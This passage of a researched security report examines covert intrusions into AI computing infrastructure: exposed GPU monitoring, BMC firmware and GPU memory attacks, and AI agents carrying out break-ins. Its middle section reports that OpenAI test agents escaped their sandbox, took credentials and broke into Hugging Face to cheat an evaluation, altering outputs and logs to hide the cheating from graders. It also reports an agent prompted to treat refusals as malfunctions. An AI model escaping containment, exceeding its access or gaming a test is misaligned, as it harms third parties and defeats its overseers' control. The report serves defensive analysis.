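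Lava also found a flaw in DCGM Exporter, one of the exposed monitoring tools, that let an outsider crash it without logging in. A crash would leave the operator with no GPU readings and might slow the work on the server. Lava's researchers first blamed careless operators, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's unmodified official package. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 28 July and has released a fix. An intruder could have used such a crash to hide GPU activity, although missing readings are more likely to attract attention than false ones.

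Rental makes it unclear who should close these openings. Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, had the largest group of exposed machines, with 71 servers exposing DCGM Exporter and 672 exposing Node Exporter. Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had set up all of the DCGM Exporter instances and most of the Node Exporter ones, and it contacted those customers. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda says that providers add capacity faster than they can secure it and that customers often don't know what they are exposing.

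Lava's sample is a poor guide to the largest AI sites. It averages about six GPUs per server and 40 per organisation, and it includes consumer graphics cards. All 12,000 GPUs would fill fewer than three of the full-size clusters in NVIDIA's blueprint. A leading AI company's training cluster should have its monitoring on a private network, so we can infer little about its security from its absence from the results.

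The location data are also uncertain. Help Net Security reports 1,967 exposed GPUs in China, while The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, which covers a later post by Lava, reports 4,724 at Chinese addresses. The two counts may come from different sets of scans. Lava warns that an IP address "is not definitive", because traffic can pass through one country while the hardware is in another.

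Nearly 60 percent of the GPUs in the sample reported zero use when Lava scanned them. Most were probably idle, since customers often rent GPUs and leave them unused. But REF3364 also made its victims' tools display zero, so a scan that relies on a server's own readings can't distinguish idle GPUs from those whose use is being hidden.

### Why most of the known intruders are miners

Trend Micro's *Cloud based GPU Attacks* calls cryptomining "by far the most common motive" for hijacking GPUs in the cloud. This is very likely true of detected intrusions, but it may not be true of all intrusions, because miners are unusually easy to detect.

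Miners earn money from computing power, so they have to use a lot of it, and they usually have to contact a mining service that network defenders already know. More machines bring in more money, so miners put the same malware on thousands of servers. One alert victim can then expose the whole campaign, as happened when the Ivanti device exposed Canto Incognito. A spy who wants a password file or a model's design needs almost no computing power and can use a tool made for one target. Copying a large model's weights would produce heavy traffic, but only during the copying.

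But even miners can be hard to spot on GPUs. Szabo and Hadad (2025), in *Crypto Miner Attack*, point out that heavy use is normal for these chips, so malicious work can blend in with the model's expected behaviour. The known cases therefore probably understate mining too, particularly on busy clusters whose owners don't check where their network traffic goes.

A few recent cases did not involve mining and were discovered in other ways. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy AI servers to run hacking tools. The operators sent requests to the models on those servers as any user would, so they didn't need to install anything, and Zenity saw them only because it was watching for such visitors. In September, attackers whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence tried for over six hours to log in to a university's GPU server and failed. IBTimes UK's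 *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that Amazon learned of the operation because the attackers had left one of their own servers open to the internet.

The third case involved Brev, an NVIDIA cloud service for developers. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes unauthorised activity on the service from 4 to 20 October 2026. The intruders may have obtained keys that open customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence that anyone had misused them, but it did not disclose how the intruders got in or whether they had reached customers' work. This could have been a quiet theft of access to AI systems by a criminal or a state, but too little is public to tell which.

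Stolen access to AI models can be as conspicuous as mining. The same article cites Wiz's account of two stolen credentials for Amazon's AI service. Thieves used one for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours and the other for roughly 1.7 million in 13 hours, at a combined list price of around $100,000. Someone was bound to notice a bill that large, but a thief who sent 50 requests a day might have kept the same access for months.

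The published cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how common espionage is in AI clusters, because they would look much the same with no spies in the clusters as with many. A proper estimate would require choosing clusters at random and examining each one thoroughly, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Neither the case reports nor the scans came from this kind of study.

The case reports and scans establish that the openings are real and that a spy could use them as easily as a cryptocurrency miner. An open Ray interface accepts jobs from anyone, and criminals have already falsified GPU readings and kept access through restarts. Miners may also pass their access to others. An operator who finds mining software and only deletes it could miss copied keys and whoever is now using them.

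## Intrusions by AI agents: incident reports and controlled tests

In the earlier cases, people carried out the intrusions, even when AI had helped them write the tools. In 2026, AI agents began carrying out intrusions themselves, usually because a person had told them to, although nobody had done so in the best-documented case.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an OpenAI test of hacking skill and had left their test environment through flaws in supporting software. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

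The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was, for the agent, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its technical report. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

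Both companies published detailed accounts, which is rare. Breached.Company counts two more accounts, one from the maker of the software the agents escaped through and one from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups that investigated on site without payment. It finds that all four accounts agree on the forensics. The table below shows both sides, with times in UTC.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
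|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other notes on an internal software server and use it to reach the internet | |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server. An alert leads responders to the hacking test, which they allow to continue | |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic. Responders find the intrusion, rebuild the server and resume testing | |
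| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again | Agents find 14 users' working login tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July | | Agents read a production machine's secrets at 04:38 and run their first command at 16:07 |
| 12 July | | Agents gain high-level access in several clusters and copy private data |
| 13 July | Agents steal the key that signs the software server's administrator passes | Agents copy source code. The company cuts off their access |
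| 16–17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and then to Hugging Face | Hugging Face confirms matching evidence |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent the first two days working on other machines. In excerpts that skybrian posted as *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company puts the time inside its own infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days". Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* imply that at most about 12,700 of the actions took place after the agents entered production. On 11 July the agents averaged more than five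 actions a minute over the whole day. The total of 17,600 includes decoy activity, so it measures how active the agents were rather than how much damage they did.

### What the agents could reach

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one underlying server. OpenAI reports that they went from a single machine to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In one cluster, their access was "administrator-equivalent" but read-only, so they could list what was there. In two others, they could also make changes, and they started new containers.

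The agents also collected credentials for several public clouds and for Hugging Face's private network, code repositories, internal messaging system and production databases, along with dozens of keys to outside services. However, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a list of approved addresses stopped the agents from connecting to a managed database, and another policy blocked a malicious script in the company's software build system. No malicious change reached the code.

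Accounts of the stolen data vary, partly because they count different things. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentions "a limited set of internal datasets" but gives no number. According to Elastic's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, the agents accessed customer content in five datasets, and the company found no tampering. Intelliway describes all five as benchmarks, or sets of test problems. OpenAI gives no total, but the items it lists fit that description, including private files from a cybersecurity benchmark and ten rows of a model-evaluation dataset. Five is therefore the best figure for customer datasets, but it excludes Hugging Face's own material, such as the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded.

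The agents' access inside OpenAI has received less attention, but it is the closest public case to a hidden intruder in a leading AI company's computing infrastructure. The environment they compromised runs training and evaluation work. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster in that environment and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

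### How each company noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry, and several of those signals together revealed the intrusion. But the system did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team, which delayed the company's response, according to the security training firm TryHackMe. The agents had arrived on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

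OpenAI took much longer to understand what its agents were doing. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test need not be stopped. The agents had been administrators of the software server for nine days when it crashed and responders discovered this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

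The decisive alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. It flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

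This did not require the agents to hide well. A hacking test is supposed to produce strange network activity, so the staff who investigated the June alert had an innocent explanation for it. In early July, the people in charge of incident response also did not know that agents from separate test runs were sharing tools and passwords.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for. The method also requires access to the model's reasoning, which only whoever runs the model has. Hugging Face could see the agents' commands but not their reasoning.

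### How the companies closed the footholds

Intelliway reports that shutting down the vulnerable component the agents were using interrupted their progress. Hugging Face then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. The agents had also used a stolen key to join an outside machine to the company's private network, and rebuilding the servers would not have disconnected that machine.

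OpenAI's first attempt to remove the agents failed. On 6 July, it brought a rebuilt software server online with the agents' route to administrator rights blocked, but within two days agents had reached the internet again by another route. On 13 July, agents stole the server's signing key, which lets anyone who has it issue valid administrator passes. Six days later, agents that ran on a different research model and had played no part in the theft found the key material, and code for using it, in files the earlier agents had left on the server. They used it to issue themselves a new pass. As OpenAI points out, agents that can issue their own passes don't need to keep a program running on the server to keep their access.

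Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six of the agents' containers and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage, and later removed the software server from that research environment. By 23 July it had reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

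To decide which credentials to replace, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had touched, so it used AI to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face says that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that the attackers' data and the credentials in the logs never left its own systems.

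Intelliway reports that this work found four times as many exposed secrets as the first scan. If Hugging Face had stopped at the first scan, its list would have omitted most of the exposed secrets, and any it failed to replace would have kept working.

### Operation Snowball

In Operation Snowball, a person directed an AI agent against a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its data centre and cloud infrastructure. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, published the case on 8 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, with a very long prompt that told it to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The attack lasted more than two weeks.

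The operator wrote in Chinese, chose which part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits, but the agent otherwise worked largely alone. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, says in Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* that the operator mainly reviewed the agent's progress and set the next objective, sometimes in a two-word message. The agent changed its approach without instructions when security software blocked one of its attempts, and it wrote a replacement for a tool that the software blocked.

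Nearly everything public about what the agent achieved comes from more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports, which the operator had left in an unprotected folder on the internet. According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and a healthcare organisation's database of user accounts. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records and a database with millions of patient records. It listed about 80 backups from a system that monitors the telecom company's managed customers, which could help an attacker map those customers' networks.

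No published account includes a victim's confirmation of these claims. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear does not say whether it checked them with a victim, how much data the agent took, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* adds that no third party has verified the scale. Two days after Malbear's post, CISA listed the flaw the agent had used to get in as actively exploited. This supports the account of the entry but not of what followed.

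The agent's own reports need extra caution because it treated the campaign as a game and scored itself, which could easily lead it to overstate its successes. It gave itself up to 50 points for a server and 2,000 for the security platform, and had 3,725 when Pham found it. A server's actual response in a transcript is better evidence than the agent's later summary.

Pham found the folder during a routine sweep for suspicious servers, so the discovery is little evidence of how well the victims' defences worked. Security software at the telecom company blocked some of the agent's actions, but it is not publicly known whether anyone there saw the alerts.

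### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months on the network, called Zero Energy, and had expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. The models had to gain administrator control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research.

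Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, give these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It is one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, although the other did most of the work.

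Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI monitored or responded to its alerts. A setup error also let the models directly reach internal services that they should have had to compromise other machines to reach, though they still had no passwords. AISI says the models started "from a position of assumed compromise". The result is strong evidence that these models can spread through a well-protected network once they are inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in.

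The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. In other respects the test may understate what the models can do, since AISI gave them no human help and thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. The models have also become more capable against industrial systems. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed.

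### Can agents stay hidden for months?

None of these cases or tests measures whether an AI agent can stay hidden for months from defenders who are looking for it. In AISI's test, nobody was looking for the model, and a run ended when it reached its goal. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports. Hugging Face had active defenders, who ended the intrusion within days. By comparison, Volt Typhoon stayed in a small Massachusetts utility's network for about 300 days.

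The Hugging Face agents were trying to get test answers, not to keep their access, and taking thousands of actions over a weekend was a reasonable way to do that. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline told Fortune (2026) that the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders, but it saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The incident is therefore poor evidence of whether a model instructed to avoid detection would be much better at concealment.

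The longest stay was inside OpenAI, where agents intermittently used the software server to reach the internet from late May until 20 July. They lasted that long because people misread what they saw, not because the agents evaded a search. An outside intruder in an AI cloud could still benefit from the same confusion, because agents there legitimately run unfamiliar code at high speed all day and an intruder's agent may look like one more job. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a related case in which a person directed several AI agents through a company's network in about ten hours. CraftedSignal (2026) estimates that this would have taken a human team two weeks, and reports that the attackers then ran their operation on the victim's own cloud AI services, where it blended into the expected traffic.

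Agents also make it easier to regain access that a defender has cut off. In March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal was using Google's Gemini agent to control eight computers at a dental clinic when security software began blocking the connections. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agent built a replacement control system in six minutes from a two-page guide written in an earlier session. The criminal's sessions with the agent spanned about a month. A dental clinic is a weak test of active defence. But as in the OpenAI incident, where new agents picked up a key and instructions that others had left, a few short files were enough for a new session to resume the intrusion.

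Cost is unlikely to stop an agent from maintaining access for a long time. At about $11 an hour, the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, an agent working non-stop would cost roughly $8,000 a month, and one that mostly waited would cost much less. Volt Typhoon's operators had to return for new passwords as the old ones changed. An agent could do that routine work against many victims at once.

Agents also leave more evidence than most human intruders. Malbear could read Snowball's transcripts, and Hugging Face decrypted the agents' hidden files with a key from the agents' own logs. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users' requests, but not when attackers run an open-weight model themselves. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that open-weight models could have similar hacking ability in 2027.

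Most of the techniques in these cases were familiar. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new elements of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Elastic has matched the intrusion's stages to existing detection rules. Defenders may therefore have less time to respond, but they can look for many of the same signs.

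A direct test of concealment would have to run for weeks or months on a network with a security team that did not know when the intrusion had begun. The team would change passwords and reinstall machines as usual, and the test would measure how long the agent kept a working foothold. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to start models from both outside and inside the network, but these changes would not add defenders.

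## Firmware and hardware tampering: laboratory findings and expert assessments

Nearly all the footholds in the cases so far were in software or accounts, so defenders could remove them by rebuilding servers and replacing passwords and keys. A foothold in firmware can survive a rebuild, which leaves firmware unchanged. Most public knowledge of firmware footholds in servers comes from laboratories, although attackers have used a few of the weaknesses found there. There is even less evidence of tampering before delivery, and policy on it relies mainly on expert judgement.

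### Why firmware outlasts a reinstall

The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, keeps its firmware, settings and user accounts on its own memory chip. Moore (2026) points out in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the host (the main part of the server) never writes to that chip. A clean reinstall of the operating system or a new disk therefore leaves everything on the chip in place.

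Security tools in the host's operating system can't directly inspect the baseboard management controller (BMC), because it has its own processor, memory and operating system. They can query it, but an altered BMC can return false answers. Some BMCs, however, can read part of the host's memory without the host's operating system detecting it.

A firmware update may fail to remove an intruder, because the BMC itself reports which version it is running. In 2021, researchers described iLOBleed, malicious firmware that attackers had put on the BMCs of HPE servers. When an administrator installed an update, iLOBleed simulated the upgrade and stayed in place. According to Moore, the malware had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command.

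An intruder with a BMC login can restart the server, change its firmware, and view its screen and use its keyboard remotely. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* adds that an intruder could send voltage commands that permanently damage the hardware, or force thousands of servers on a management network to restart endlessly. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, was describing possible attacks, not an actual incident.

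### What NVIDIA and Binarly found

NVIDIA's AI servers rely on baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Its security researchers examined a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers use. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. The researchers first presented the work in 2023.

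Several of the flaws required a BMC login, but one let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. From the BMC, the researchers took control of the host's operating system without a host password. It helped that Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start, was off on the test server, but the researchers confirmed that they could also turn it off from the BMC. The firmware lacked several protections long standard on ordinary computers, which made the flaws easier to exploit. AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated the release of patches with its customers.

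To gain lasting control of a BMC, an intruder usually has to install altered firmware, and the BMC is supposed to reject any update without the maker's valid digital signature. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how the firmware security company Binarly got altered firmware past this check on two Supermicro server boards. An attacker would first need administrator access to the BMC, but could then use the flaws to turn temporary control into control that survives a reinstall of the host.

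NVIDIA's researchers had found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. Binarly found a way to bypass that fix, as well as a similar flaw on another board, and both findings were disclosed in September. The second flaw also defeated the board's root of trust, the component that every later check depends on. At start-up, the board verified only the first programs to run and not the core of the operating system that loaded after them, so it could pass its own check while running altered code.

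*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Binarly also bypassed Supermicro's next fixes, and that a third round of patches in January 2026 closed the problem. An operator who installed every update promptly was still exposed for about a year. Ivanov found two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on one board the new check ran in a part of the BMC where an intruder with full control might be able to bypass it. There is no public sign that attackers used these flaws. For one of the two flaws from September 2025, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records CISA's assessment, made within days of disclosure, as "Exploitation: none".

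### Attacks on BMCs outside the laboratory

In June 2025, CISA added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The flaw, which Eclypsium had disclosed in March, let anyone who could reach the BMC's management interface skip the login and gain full administrator control.

AMI had a patch ready but could not deliver it to most of the affected servers itself. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, and that each maker had to pass the fix on to its own customers. According to GCVE, CISA set a deadline of 16 July 2025, three weeks after the listing, and marked the flaw's use by ransomware groups as unknown.

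A CISA listing shows that attackers used the flaw, but not against whom or how often. It also doesn't show that anyone installed persistent malicious firmware. iLOBleed is much better evidence of that, because researchers found the firmware itself. Attackers had been using BMC flaws for years before CISA first listed one. Moore cites ransomware attacks in 2018. None of these accounts mentions an AI cluster.

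### The 2026 disclosures

In April 2026, Cisco fixed a flaw in the controllers of its servers. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) explains that an attacker who could reach the controller's web interface could change any user's password, including an administrator's, without logging in. There were no known attacks, and installing the update was the only complete remedy.

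A more widespread weakness is in IPMI, a management protocol that many BMCs use and whose current version dates from 2004. Before a user has logged in, the BMC sends back a code derived from the account's password. An attacker can test guesses against that code on their own computers, so the BMC registers no failed logins. Security researchers have known about this since 2013, but there is no patch because the protocol's specification requires BMCs to send the code.

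Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered from the public internet, 24,650 of which returned a password hash. Lava judged that about a third of the passwords were recoverable. It also tested two BMCs at a US company that rents out whole GPU servers, and both still had their factory passwords. The company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. Supermicro, which made most of the BMCs in the scan, told customers to change default passwords during setup and said it would consider longer ones.

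One of the exposed login pages showed a ransom note. Someone had evidently changed what the BMC displayed, but Lava could not confirm that they had encrypted anything on the server.

The largest set of findings came in August from runZero, a security firm that Moore co-founded. Over about a month, its researchers used AI models to help take apart 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. They confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical. Most require a valid login to exploit. In four cases, in products from three makers, an attacker with no login could gain administrator control. One less severe flaw lets an intruder leave code on the BMC that survives a reset. This doesn't require changing the firmware, so checking the firmware alone could miss the code.

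Moore also estimated how many devices an intruder could take over without having or guessing a password:

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Return a password-derived code before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Needed no password, from flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Need no password, with the new flaws included | 22.9% | 29.2% |

Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* covers a second talk on the same research and gives somewhat different percentages but a similar rise. The internet column understates the problem on real devices because more than a fifth of the machines that answered were decoys.

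The internal column matters more to an AI cloud, which should keep its BMCs on a private network. The sample comes from runZero's corporate customers, so the rate in AI clouds may be quite different. Still, the internal rate suggests that many operators rely on the private network to keep intruders out and do little to protect the BMCs on it. An intruder who got onto a management network like those in the sample could expect to take over more than a quarter of the devices without a password.

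Some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Supermicro, NVIDIA, Google and others use in their products or data centres. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), runZero's disclosure of 15 September, describes critical flaws that let attackers bypass the firmware's login and raise a user's privileges. One mistake in this shared code can affect many companies' servers at once. However, Chamorro and Weekly write in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that the internet company was moving to OpenBMC partly because it could then fix flaws sooner than with a manufacturer's proprietary firmware.

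Fixes for the other products were still pending when runZero announced its findings. In the meantime, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises operators to restrict BMC access to trusted addresses, keep the controllers off the internet, and monitor every remaining route to them.

### Memory faults in GPUs

Other research examines attacks on the GPU's memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are packed in rows. Reading one row repeatedly and rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. A program can use this effect to change data it has no permission to write.

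In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce such bit flips in an NVIDIA GPU, and they used them to damage another user's AI model. *GPUBreach* (2026) extended the attack to take control of the whole server. Error-correcting memory (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, was enough to stop both attacks, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced far more flips, including groups of two or three that ECC could not repair. On one card, they gained full administrator rights on the host with ECC turned on. Their results depend heavily on the chip:

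| GPUs tested | Memory type | Bit flips | Control of the host with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | GDDR6 | Yes | Not tested |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, RTX 3080 Mobile and several RTX Ada cards | GDDR6 or GDDR6X | None | |
| A30 | HBM2 | None | |

The team rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the takeover worked with ECC on for all four vulnerable cards, which goes beyond what the team tested.

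The attacker must already be able to run programs on the GPU. Finding usable bit flips on the A6000 took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could crash the card about once an hour.

GPUThor lets an ordinary GPU user take over a server, but it does not by itself give lasting access. The administrator rights outlast the GPU program that obtained them, but a restart clears the flipped bits, which are in working memory. To keep access after a restart, an intruder would have to use those rights to install something else, such as altered firmware, and the paper does not demonstrate that step.

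The attack also has not yet been shown to threaten the largest training clusters. The vulnerable cards are for workstations, although some clouds rent them out. Leading AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the team found no bit flips on the A30, which has HBM, or in 2025 on the A100, a server GPU that many companies have used for training. Lin and colleagues argue that the A100 and later server GPUs use a similar type of ECC, which groups of three flips would also defeat. That is plausible, but an attacker would first have to produce the flips on those GPUs.

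NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August. The Next Web reports that the notice recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, which limits the host memory a device can reach. It also advises operators to watch error reports and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware. Until then, they advise against sharing one physical GPU between customers who don't trust each other.

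### From one tenant to the next

Customers who rent a whole physical server (a "bare metal" service) have full control of its operating system, which often gives them a route to its BMC as well. Moore explains that on many servers, software with administrator rights on the host can command the BMC through an internal channel without a BMC password. This is convenient for a company that owns its servers but risky for one that rents them to strangers.

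In 2019, Eclypsium's Cloudborne research showed that malicious BMC firmware on a rented cloud server could remain when the provider gave the server to another customer. There is no confirmed public case of an attacker reaching a later tenant this way.

Providers have since tightened their practice, at least in part. According to Moore, bare-metal providers disable the internal channel because it would give a tenant control of the BMC. Chamorro and Weekly describe similar precautions in an older account of Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare limits which host programs can contact the BMC, disables default accounts, and logs every login, restart and firmware change. Its task is easier than a rental company's because it decides what runs on its machines.

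Management software can reopen a route to the BMC that the provider has closed on the server. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (July 2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, open-source software that prepares physical servers for each new cloud customer. A user with permission to set up a server directly through Ironic could also send commands to that server's BMC. Not every tenant has that permission, and the advisory lists fixed versions, but the flaw affected many releases.

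The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) quotes Lava's warning that one exposed BMC in a bare-metal AI data centre could put several organisations' work at risk. How often that danger is real depends on what providers do with each server between customers. There seem to be no public figures on how many compare its firmware with a known-good copy or rewrite it.

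A tenant has little chance of finding an altered BMC from the host. Attestation, in which a device signs a report of the software it started with, could help, but Binarly's work on Supermicro boards shows that such a report is useful only for the parts of the start-up process it covers.

### Tampering before delivery

An attacker who alters a component before it reaches the data centre doesn't have to break in. According to Moore, network adapters, power supplies and GPUs share an internal management connection with the BMC, and neither side has to prove its identity. A counterfeit or second-hand part on that connection could send harmful data to the BMC, and runZero found flaws in how some BMCs process such data.

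This establishes a possible route but gives little evidence of how often anyone uses it. No public report confirms a deliberately planted hardware implant in an AI data centre. That is weak evidence of safety, because few operators can take a finished circuit board apart and compare it with its design. This difficulty doesn't make an implant likely, however, since a state that can steal passwords or find software flaws has cheaper options, and a discovered implant could expose the supplier that installed it.

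IAPS, which consulted 21 specialists, named hardware supply-chain attacks as one of three neglected threats to AI data centres. It was especially concerned that attackers could alter cables, cooling and power systems before installation, and it considered parts made in China the riskiest. Another of the three threats is the side-channel attack, in which an attacker infers secrets such as encryption keys from a device's power use or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS called for government research on both problems and suggested that DARPA, the US defence research agency, appoint two programme managers for them.

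### Security levels and the missing standard

In an earlier and larger set of interviews, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, asked 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, how to protect model weights from theft. It defined five security levels, each describing the measures needed against a more capable class of attacker, with the most capable states at the top.

RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from those states, and that developing the necessary defences might take about five years. Some of the measures it recommended, such as isolated networks for training and physical limits on how much data can leave, would also hinder a hidden intruder.

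The levels are an imperfect guide to covert access because RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not attacks on a model's integrity or availability. A site could make its weights very hard to copy and still be vulnerable to someone who alters a training run or shuts down servers through their BMCs.

IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. It proposed that NIST write one in stages, starting with current best practice and later adding protection against attacks by advanced states. By 2026 there was more preparatory work, including NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres and the Foundation for American Innovation's proposals, but neither is a finished standard that operators have to meet.

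Official progress has been slow. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* found that those standards had "yet to be produced" and that no single federal agency was responsible for data centre security. The think tank wants the government to designate AI data centres as a critical infrastructure sector and set minimum requirements for cyber and physical security.

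It estimates that closing the gaps would take an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion for computing capacity. If the estimate is roughly right, cost isn't the main obstacle. Delay could be expensive, though, because companies are building data centres very quickly, and IAPS argues that building security features into a new one is simpler and cheaper than adding them later.

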